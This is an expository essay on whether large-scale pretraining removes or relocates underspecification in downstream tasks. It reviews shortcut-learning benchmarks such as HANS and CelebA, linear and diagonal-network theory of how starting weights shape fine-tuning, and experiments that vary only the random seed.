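# Does large-scale pretraining resolve underspecification in downstream tasks?

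## Underspecification and what pretraining might do about it

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier trained only on red squares and blue circles. The classifier can sort these perfectly by shape or by colour, but a blue square would go with the squares under the first rule and with the circles under the second. The training set favours neither rule, even though whoever collected the pictures presumably had one in mind. A label for one blue square would show which rule was intended, but with real data the developer often does not know which examples are missing.

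Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define it for a whole training pipeline. The pipeline picks a predictor $f$ from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model can represent, and it does so by making the average error on the training distribution $P$ as small as it can:

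$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting $f(X)$ when the right label is $Y$. The developer then checks $f$ on held-out examples from the same distribution. Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of predictors whose error is close to the lowest possible. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different predictors in $\mathcal{F}^*$, and this matters when they behave differently on data from other distributions. Held-out testing cannot distinguish these predictors because it measures only $\mathcal{R}_P$. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions satisfy every equation exactly.

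### Structural failure, and a case in between

Models can also fail in use through what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, in which the wrong rule is more accurate on the training distribution. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The surgeon may have known things that the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored the ink would score worse on held-out data. Two training runs on such data should therefore end up with the same defect. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains both good and bad rules, and different runs can learn different ones. One can test for underspecification by retraining the same pipeline several times and checking whether models with equal scores on ordinary held-out data perform differently on harder evaluations, as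 D'Amour and colleagues did in vision, language and medicine.

If models trained by the same pipeline behave differently, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all fail in the same way, the cause is less clear. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied tasks in which the intended feature fully determines the label, so a model gains nothing by using a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used). They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input dimensions. One dimension always matched the label. Another, the shortcut, had values ten times as large and matched the label about 90% of the time. The rest were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, the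 model's accuracy was below 40%.

A model can learn a shortcut even when the right rule fits the training data perfectly, because gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the solution that separates the classes with the smallest weights. A shortcut feature with large values needs only a small weight, and the model fits the few exceptions by memorising the noise in them. Puli and colleagues prove that for a strong enough shortcut, this happens with high probability over draws of the training data, so a pipeline can fail the same way every time. The outcome depends on a prior, meaning a preference among rules that fit the data, present before the model sees the data, and pretraining changes that prior.

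### How pretraining enters

Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before applying it to the task of interest. The pretraining task is often useful only as preparation. For example, the language model BERT, which became the usual starting point for language tasks around 2019, was pretrained to fill in missing words. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for systems of this kind, which developers adapt to many tasks.

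A developer can adapt a pretrained model to a task in several ways. Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights on data from the task. Linear probing freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a new final layer. Zero-shot use involves no training on the task; the developer describes the task in text instead. This works for models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and accompanying text. Full fine-tuning typically gives the highest accuracy on data like the training set, according to *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024).

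Pretraining can affect underspecification because it changes where training on the task starts. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) points out that networks trained from scratch and networks fine-tuned from pretrained weights reach the same training loss but perform very differently on test data. The task data alone cannot explain that difference.

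A random seed is the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A fine-tuned model depends on two seeds, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning. Changing the pretraining seed means repeating pretraining, which takes much more compute than repeating fine-tuning. A stress test supplements a model's ordinary score by testing which rule the model has learned. It may compare accuracy across subgroups, use test data collected in another way, or change one input and check whether the output changes as it should.

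### The recurring datasets and measures

The standard stress test for language is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Models usually learn this task from MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of sentence pairs. When every word of the second sentence in an MNLI pair also appears in the first, the first usually implies the second. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support this word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut, because 133 of them have a negation only in the first sentence, and a model can handle those with a separate rule about negation.

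HANS contains pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the actor". It also covers two narrower versions of the shortcut, in which the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete grammatical unit within it. Each of the three versions has 10,000 pairs generated from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer on half of them. Guessing would score 50%. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019 all did well on MNLI, but they mostly scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails. BERT, one of the four, did better than the others on some kinds of pair, but its accuracy was 0% when the subject and object swapped places. Other work had already shown that BERT could handle grammar that requires telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed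 much of the failure to the scarcity of counterexamples in MNLI.

The usual image example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to train models to tell blond hair from dark, with gender as the shortcut. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. They reported worst-group accuracy, which here is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of hair colour and gender the model classifies least accurately. A standard fine-tuned network scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

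Such a failure would barely show up in an ordinary test. Blond men make up about 0.85% of the training images, so a model could get every one of them wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on a test set with the same mix. The network could also learn the right rule. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network to minimise error on its worst group, with a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% while average accuracy fell only to 93.5%. Puli and colleagues also give hair colour as an example of a feature that fully determines its label. CelebA is therefore a case of underspecification, or very nearly one, unlike the ink marks.

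Results on CelebA may not carry over to other tasks. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) estimated how much of each benchmark's difficulty comes from the shortcut by comparing an ordinary model with one trained to give rare groups more weight. CelebA scored highest of the benchmarks they compared, so it does measure what it is supposed to measure. But they also found that the ranking of remedies differs greatly between benchmarks, and the best method on Waterbirds was second worst on another. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) adds that such datasets pose a narrow task and require someone to have identified the shortcut beforehand.

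The last measure, effective robustness, compares models on ordinary data and on shifted data, meaning test data that differ from the training distribution. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced it because raw accuracy on shifted data is misleading. Suppose one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second wins on shifted data, yet it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. Taori and colleagues therefore fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, using models trained in the standard way, and count only what a model achieves above it:

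$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f))$$

Across 204 models for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, only training on larger and more varied data raised $\rho$ on several natural shifts. The gains were small (2.1 points for one of the better models), and some models trained on far more data gained nothing. CLIP later seemed to do much better. Bommasani and colleagues report that it matched a standard network's 76% accuracy on ImageNet and beat it by 35 points on sketches of the same objects.

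Part of that advantage depends on which test set counts as the ordinary test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on captioned web images. The CLIP models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when held-out web images were used instead. When Shi and colleagues controlled for accuracy on both tests at once, CLIP's gains shrank.

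Good effective robustness is rather weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule instead of a shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited the leading domain generalisation benchmarks and found that most contain no shift that would penalise a model for relying on a shortcut. Where shortcuts do cause failures, average accuracy can hide them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets, sometimes more than half of the shifted test set, on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Worst-group accuracy and HANS test more directly whether a model has learned the intended rule, but only for the shortcuts they cover.

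### Removal or relocation

One hypothesis is that pretraining removes the problem. Large enough pretraining datasets already include blue squares and blond men, so the model would start the task biased toward the features people care about. Bommasani and colleagues give this view some support, noting that pretrained language models can learn quickly from the few counterexamples in a dataset. Salaudeen, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, describes and disagrees with a trend of assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

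The rival hypothesis is that pretraining relocates the open choice to the pretraining data and the pretraining run. The downstream data still don't determine whether the model uses shape or colour, so the choice depends on what the pretrained model happened to absorb. Bommasani and colleagues also supply support for this hypothesis. They argue that the prior that helps a model extrapolate can also carry over harmful associations from the pretraining data, and that every model adapted from a flawed one inherits the flaw.

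| What the experimenter varies or measures | Removal predicts | Relocation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed, with one pretrained model | Little variation | Little variation |
| Pretraining seed | Little variation | Models may settle on different rules |
| Accuracy where the shortcut fails | High, if pretraining is broad enough | High or low, depending on the task and the pretraining data |
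| Pretraining data | Little effect once they are broad enough | A different choice of rule |

The experiment in the first row is the easiest to run, but it cannot separate removal from relocation. Nor can one good score on HANS or CelebA, since under relocation the pretraining data could happen to favour the right rule. A poor score counts against removal, but the model may have been too small or its data too narrow, so the trend with scale matters more than any single result. The most informative experiments change the pretraining itself. A third possibility is that the task data and the fine-tuning seed still largely determine which rule a pretrained model learns. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that pretraining helps with some kinds of shift but not others, so the answer may differ from task to task.

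Low variance is easy to mistake for success. If a hundred fine-tuned copies of a model all sort the blue square by colour, something has led them to use colour, but every copy is wrong for a user who meant shape. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a close parallel in language models that write code. There, the ambiguity was in the task description instead of the training set, and the comparison was between ten repeated answers from one model. On 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks from one benchmark, depending on the model, all ten programs behaved identically. The models often missed the intended reading, and a developer who looked only for disagreement would have had no warning on the tasks where all ten programs agreed.

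## Theory: what the starting weights decide and what the data decide

When fine-tuned copies of one model all learn the same rule, the most likely cause is something they share, such as their pretrained starting weights. In simple models, one can calculate exactly how much of the result depends on the starting weights and how much on the task data.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this for logistic regression, a linear classifier. The model multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total gives the predicted label $y$, which is 1 or −1. Training minimises the logistic loss:

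$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right)$$

Their theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the training inputs all lie in a subspace $W$ with fewer than $d$ dimensions, so some combinations of features never vary. In a set of red squares and blue circles, for example, shape never varies separately from colour. Second, the loss reaches its minimum at some finite weights, which rules out data that a linear model can classify perfectly. Gradient descent from starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$, with a suitable learning rate, then converges to

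$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{data}} + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the component of the starting weights that is orthogonal to every training input, and it comes through training unchanged. The reason lies in the gradient:

$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{y\,x}{1+e^{\,y\,w^\top x}}$$

The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every step of gradient descent lies in $W$. The orthogonal component also has no effect on the loss, because its product with each training input is zero. Inside $W$ the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from every starting point.

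The model's predictions for inputs inside $W$ therefore depend only on the data, while its predictions elsewhere also depend on the starting weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this to distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. An in-support shift changes only how often familiar kinds of input appear. For instance, most cats in the training photographs might be indoors and most dogs outdoors, with the proportions reversed in use. An out-of-support shift introduces new kinds of input, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs were taken by day. By analogy with the theorem, pretraining should affect only the model's performance under out-of-support shifts, and their results with fine-tuned image models are broadly consistent with this. The theorem doesn't determine whether that effect is good or bad.

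### A two-feature example

The arithmetic is easier with squared error. Suppose an object's first coordinate is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and its second is 1 for red and −1 for blue. Every training input is a red square, $(1,1)$, with target 2. The model outputs $w_1+w_2$ for a red square, so any weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly. Blue circles with target −2 would put the same condition on the weights.

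The gradient of $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$ is the same for both weights, so they change by equal amounts at every step and $w_1-w_2$ keeps its starting value. That difference is the model's output for a blue square, $(1,-1)$.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for a blue square | Final weights if the data include a blue square with target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | (2, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
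| (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | −2 | (2, 0) |

All three models have zero training error. The second sorts by shape and the third by colour, while the first does not classify blue squares either way. Adding one blue square with target 2 to the training data adds the condition $w_1-w_2=2$, and only $(2,0)$ meets both conditions. The starting weights then no longer affect the fully trained model.

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule for linear models trained with squared error. If gradient descent reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution nearest to its starting point, whatever the step size and however the data are shuffled into random batches. The solution can therefore change if the starting weights do.

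This would explain why models trained from scratch disagree. If the starting weights are random and treat the two features alike, about half the runs will sort blue squares by shape and half by colour. Runs that share a pretrained starting point will all use the same rule. But developers often add a new final layer with random weights before fine-tuning. Those weights depend on the fine-tuning seed, so different runs could still learn different rules.

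### How long the starting weights matter

The theorem describes the end of training, but real training stops earlier. This matters when counterexamples are present but rare, as blond men are in CelebA.

Suppose 1% of the training examples are blue squares with target 2 and the rest are red squares. Under gradient descent on the average squared error, the error shrinks much faster on red squares than on blue ones, because red squares contribute 99 times as much to the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, a model that starts at $(-1,1)$ fits the red squares almost perfectly within 100 steps, but its output for a blue square is still about −0.68 and turns positive only after about 173 steps. A model that starts at $(1,-1)$ gets blue squares right throughout. So pretraining could affect the outcome of an in-support shift if training stops early enough, even though by the theorem it has no effect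 there in the limit.

Large networks often classify their training data perfectly. The logistic loss, the usual loss for classification, then keeps falling as the weights grow without limit, which breaks the theorem's second assumption. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that in this case the direction of a linear model's weights converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, whatever the starting weights.

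Pretraining can still matter because this convergence is extremely slow. In the red-square example, with label 1, logistic loss and starting weights $(-1,1)$, the sum $w_1+w_2$ grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while $w_1-w_2$ stays at −2. The model therefore always misclassifies a blue square. It even misclassifies a slightly less blue square, $(1,-0.9)$, until the sum reaches 38, which takes about $1.6\times10^{16}$ steps at a learning rate of 1. The limit is also not always the intended rule. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the bias towards a wide margin led the model to the shortcut.

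Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can erase the starting weights. It would gradually pull $w_1-w_2$ towards zero, since no gradient from the red squares restores that difference. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) shows that under AdamW, a widely used optimiser, the weights after any number of steps are a weighted average of the starting weights and all the updates since, and the share of the starting weights decays towards zero. Fine-tuning often has too few steps and too low a learning rate for this to matter. With a learning rate of 0.00002, weight decay of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, decay alone removes about 0.2% of the starting weights.

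Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so their updates need not stay inside $W$. The outcome may still depend on the starting weights. Gunasekar and colleagues showed this for AdaGrad, an earlier optimiser of this type, whose final direction can depend on both the starting weights and the step size, even with a logistic-type loss.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much real networks still depend on their starting weights after training. They trained image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, and varied only the size of the random starting weights. Under plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate and batches of 128, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, although the networks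 fit more than 99.5% of the training examples at every starting weight size. Training for 5,000 epochs barely changed this gap. With Adam the gap was 4.3 points, and with a well-tuned standard recipe it disappeared.

How long the starting weights matter thus depends on the whole training recipe. But Das and colleagues varied only the size of random weights, and pretrained weights differ from random ones in many other ways. Fine-tuning also tends to use smaller steps than training from scratch, which should preserve more of the starting weights.

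### How pretraining makes some features cheaper

In a linear model, pretraining affects fine-tuning only by setting the weights' starting values. In a network with more than one layer, it can also change how easily fine-tuning learns a feature. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in diagonal linear networks, which are about the simplest networks that show it.

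Such a network still computes a weighted sum of its input features, but each coefficient $\beta_d$ is the product of a hidden weight and an output weight. The network subtracts a second such product to allow negative coefficients. The gradient for an output weight is proportional to the hidden weight it multiplies, so a feature with a large hidden weight gains a large coefficient quickly. Pretraining on a task that uses a feature enlarges that feature's hidden weight.

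Anguita and colleagues pretrain the network to zero error and then prepare it for the new task. They keep the sizes of the hidden weights, set every output weight to a chosen value $\gamma$, and balance the positive and negative products so that the network outputs zero for every input. Then they fine-tune to zero training error. They prove that fine-tuning ends at the fitting solution with the lowest total penalty $\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$, where

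$$q_k(z)=\frac{\sqrt{k}}{4}\left(u\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\,u+1-\sqrt{1+u^2}\right),\qquad u=\frac{2z}{\sqrt{k}}$$

$$k_d=\left(2c(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\hat\beta_d/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2\right)^2$$

This penalty arises from gradient descent, not from a term added to the loss. Here $\hat\beta_d$ is the coefficient of feature $d$ after pretraining, and $c$ is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The relative scale $\lambda$ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the hidden weights start out larger than the output weights. A larger pretrained coefficient increases $k_d$, which lowers the penalty on using the feature.

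When $c=0.001$ and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 0, a feature with a pretrained coefficient of 1 has $\sqrt{k_d}$ of about 2.002, and the penalty for giving it a coefficient of 1 on the new task is about 0.23. For a feature unused in pretraining, $\sqrt{k_d}$ is 0.004 and the penalty for the same coefficient is about 2.95, nearly 13 times as large.

In the red-square problem, the two coefficients again must sum to 2. The slope of the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{arcsinh}(2z/\sqrt{k})$, and the total penalty is lowest when the slopes for the two features are equal. The coefficients are therefore proportional to $\sqrt{k_d}$. If pretraining used shape and not colour, fine-tuning ends with coefficients of about 1.996 for shape and 0.004 for colour, and the output for a blue square is about 1.99. If pretraining used colour and not shape, the output is about −1.99.

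Both networks output zero for a blue square before fine-tuning but learn opposite rules during it, so testing their predictions beforehand would not have shown which rule each would learn. As in the linear model, a labelled blue square in the fine-tuning data would determine the rule, because the penalty only ranks solutions that fit the data.

### Four regimes

How strongly pretraining affects the penalty depends on the scales of the weights. Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes using two terms from earlier theory. Training is "lazy" when the network's features barely change, and "rich" when they adapt to the task. In these networks, rich training tends to end with a few large coefficients and lazy training with many small ones.

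| Regime | Approximate penalty | Settings that produce it | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, pretraining-independent | Sum of the coefficients' absolute values | $\lambda$ near −1, small $\gamma$ | New task uses different features from pretraining |
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | Sum of squares, each divided by the size of the pretrained coefficient | Small $c$, $\lambda$ near 1 | New task uses the same features |
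| Lazy, pretraining-independent | Sum of squares | Very large $c$ or $\gamma$ | None of the three kinds of task compared |
| Rich, pretraining-dependent | Between the first two | Small $c$ and $\gamma$, intermediate $\lambda$ | New task uses a subset of the pretrained features |

A network cannot fully benefit from both reuse and sparsity. Anguita and colleagues measure the percentage change in the penalty when a coefficient grows by 1%. For the new coefficient, the change lies between 1 (the most sparse) and 2. For the pretrained coefficient, it lies between 0 and −1 (the most dependent on pretraining). The two numbers always add up to at least 1, so they can't be 1 and −1 at once. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) had earlier found a similar trade-off. In the worked case above, the numbers for the pretrained feature are about 1.89 and −0.89, which puts it close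 to the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime.

Pretraining can also lose its influence. If $\gamma$ is 10 instead of 0 in the worked case, $\gamma^2$ is much larger than the difference that pretraining made, and the coefficients for shape and colour are about 1.01 and 0.99. The network's prediction for blue squares is then ambiguous again. A very large $c$ has the same effect. When $\lambda$ is close to −1, the hidden weights stay small even after pretraining, so little carries over. Pretraining on too little data also produces little worth reusing.

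In the rich, pretraining-independent regime, however, $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$ all have coefficients whose absolute values sum to 2. The limiting penalty is therefore the same for all three, and any small difference left over from pretraining could still determine which one training reaches.

To see whether these scales matter in ordinary networks, Anguita and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this with fifty random pairs. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers generally improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as they expected from the theory. But they did not control how many features the two tasks shared, and they measured how well the network learned the new classes rather than which of two rules it learned when both fit the data.

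Resetting the network's output to zero is also unlike ordinary full fine-tuning, which usually keeps most of what the pretrained network computes. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, leave the pretrained coefficients in place. In the limit where the hidden and output weights are equal in size, the penalty becomes

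$$R(\beta)=\sum_{j\ \text{unused}}|\beta_j|+\sum_{i\ \text{pretrained}}\left(|\beta_i|-\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_i)\,\beta_i\right)$$

A pretrained feature now has no penalty as long as its coefficient keeps its sign, whatever the coefficient's size. If the sign reverses, the penalty is twice the size of the new coefficient. For a feature that pretraining left unused, the penalty is the absolute value of its new coefficient. If pretraining gave colour a positive coefficient and shape none, training on the red-square problem ends at $(0,2)$, which uses only colour.

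The same penalty can greatly reduce the data needed when the inherited features are relevant. Suppose 20 of 10,000 features matter, and pretraining has found 15 of them, with the correct signs, and no irrelevant features. Without noise, the number of examples needed to recover the true coefficients is roughly proportional to $20+5\ln(10{,}000)\approx 66$, compared with about 204 if pretraining found none.

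But the penalty treats relevant and irrelevant pretrained features alike. Without noise, enough data still removes the irrelevant ones. With noise, Declèves and colleagues stop training early to avoid fitting the noise, and under their guarantee some irrelevant pretrained features can remain however large the sample. Their coefficients must become small, though, because the error bound shrinks as the sample grows. This setting is probably easier than most real cases of shortcut learning, because its input features are statistically independent. In CelebA, gender and hair colour are correlated, and more data of the same kind would do little to separate them.

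### What the models leave out

All these models treat "shape" and "colour" as ready-made inputs. A deep network has to build such features from pixels or words, and pretraining affects which ones it builds. So whether the task data vary in some direction depends partly on the network's representation. Two photographs that differ only in lighting can have very different representations in one network and nearly the same representation in another. Full fine-tuning can also change the features, and *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* proves that this can harm accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

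Theory has begun to cover networks that learn features. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, find that the benefit of pretraining in infinitely wide networks depends on the amount of data for each task, how closely the tasks align and how strongly the network learns features. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a small nonlinear network that needs one more feature than it learned in pretraining. If the output weights adapt much faster than the hidden ones, fine-tuning can learn the missing feature and keep the old ones. The number of examples this takes grows with the size of the input but not with the number of old features, and training from a random start takes more.

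So a pretrained network can still learn new features. But Boursier and Flammarion assume that pretraining found its features exactly and that the new task needs all of them, so their result does not cover a network that inherited a shortcut.

The largest gap in this theory is that it doesn't model the content of real pretraining data. Declèves and colleagues take the pretrained coefficients as given, while Anguita and colleagues draw the useful features at random and set the overlap between tasks by hand. Neither analysis can predict whether pretraining on a billion captioned photographs makes shape easier for a downstream model to use than colour. The equations hold whether pretraining favours the intended solution or a different one, so they show that pretraining can select one of the solutions that fit the downstream data, but not that it selects the intended one.

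Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that pretraining can select a worse solution. They cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues in which classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were highly sensitive to tennis balls in images, while classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10 were not particularly sensitive to them. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. If they began to appear in the images to be classified, the pretrained model would be less reliable than the one trained only on CIFAR-10.

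## Repeated training runs that differ only in the random seed

In theory, the starting weights can determine which rule a model learns when several fit the task data equally well. Researchers measure how often this happens in real models by training the same model many times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the spread of scores on an ordinary test with the spread on a stress test.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. Their forecasting model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the early data determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.4 per day fits $\beta=1.4$ and $D=1$ as well as it fits $\beta=0.5$ and $D=10$. But about 5% of the population is infectious at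 the peak with the first pair of values, and about 48% with the second. The forecast that gradient descent produces depends on the value of $D$ it starts from.

In their experiments with neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues check three things about the spread in stress-test accuracy across runs. The spread should be large compared with the spread on the ordinary test, or with the differences between published models. It should be hard to predict from ordinary test scores, since otherwise a developer could keep the run with the best ordinary score. It should also reflect real differences between the runs rather than chance variation from a finite test set, so they calculate how much accuracy would vary if the errors fell at random among the runs.

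Changing the seed produces only some of the models that a pipeline could return, so a small spread across seeds doesn't prove that the data determined the model's behavior.

### A hundred fine-tunings of one BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The seed changed only the random weights of the new final layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. Accuracy varied much more on HANS, the stress test for the word-overlap shortcut. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%.

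If pretraining had removed underspecification or relocated it, runs with the same pretrained weights should behave alike. The differences between runs better fit the third possibility, that the task data and the fine-tuning seed still largely determine the rule. The seed can affect the rule through the random final layer, as the theory suggested, and through the order of the examples.

However, McCoy and colleagues found wide variation between runs only for the broadest version of the shortcut, where all the words of the second sentence appear somewhere in the first. On the pairs where this version fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best of the 100 runs was only slightly better than chance. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 14% when the second sentence was an unbroken stretch of the first, and from 3% to 24% when it was a complete grammatical unit. On passive sentences no run exceeded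 4%. So on most of the pairs where the shortcut fails, the runs agreed on the wrong answer.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for the layers where these runs differ. They took the ten best and ten worst runs on the word-overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one run to the later layers of another. Joining two runs at an early layer reduced MNLI accuracy very little, whichever runs they combined. When they joined runs beyond about three-quarters of the network's depth, combining a good run with a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, but combining two good runs or two bad ones still had almost no effect.

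The good and bad runs therefore share most of their features and diverge in the last few layers. This is consistent with the pretrained model already having the features needed for both rules, and the fine-tuning seed affecting which rule the last layers use. Brown and colleagues note that the good runs are good only relative to the bad ones, since they reached only about 50%.

### Whether a stronger pretrained model varies less

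BERT is an early and fairly small pretrained model, so more pretraining might reduce the variation. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50, a standard network, from scratch on ImageNet 50 times. They also took BiT, a larger network that Google had pretrained on JFT-300M, its internal collection of about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. All 30 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed in the fine-tuning seed and the initial values of the new weights.

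One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies corruptions such as pixelation to the ImageNet test photographs. The other, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy of each set of runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, all in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50, from scratch | BiT, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
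| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

BiT is far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its accuracy does not consistently vary less between runs. Its standard deviation is a third of ResNet-50's on pixelated images and more than twice as large on low-contrast images and ObjectNet. Some of the increase could arise because ResNet-50's accuracy on low-contrast images is so low that it has little room to fall. Dividing each standard deviation by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the mean accuracy, roughly corrects for this. BiT's spread is then still about 1.4 times as large as ResNet-50's on low-contrast images and 2.2 times as large on ObjectNet.

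Pretraining looks better when runs are compared on individual predictions. On average, two ResNet-50 runs give different answers on 50.9% of ObjectNet images, while two BiT runs differ on 25.3%. On ImageNet the figures are 16.0% and 6.4%. But the runs also agree on some wrong answers. Two BiT runs agree on 74.7% of ObjectNet images, and a run is right on only 52.0%, so the two must give the same wrong answer on at least 22.7%. The same calculation for ResNet-50 gives at least 23.2%. Pretraining made the runs more accurate and made them agree more often, but these figures don't show that it made shared mistakes rarer.

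For both networks, the accuracy differences were larger than randomly distributed errors would produce on ObjectNet, but not on ImageNet. The ObjectNet differences were still small, at half a percentage point for BiT. BiT differs from ResNet-50 in size as well as pretraining data, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, underspecified behaviour may account for more of the remaining room for improvement on shifted data.

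D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in two medical systems, both built on networks pretrained on ImageNet. Ten versions of a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions that were equally well calibrated on the familiar cameras differed visibly in calibration on the new one. In ten versions of a model for skin conditions, accuracy on some skin types varied more than overall accuracy. Sampling noise could explain the variation for one of the two skin types that varied most, but it was a less plausible explanation for the other ($p=0.03$). D'Amour and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory.

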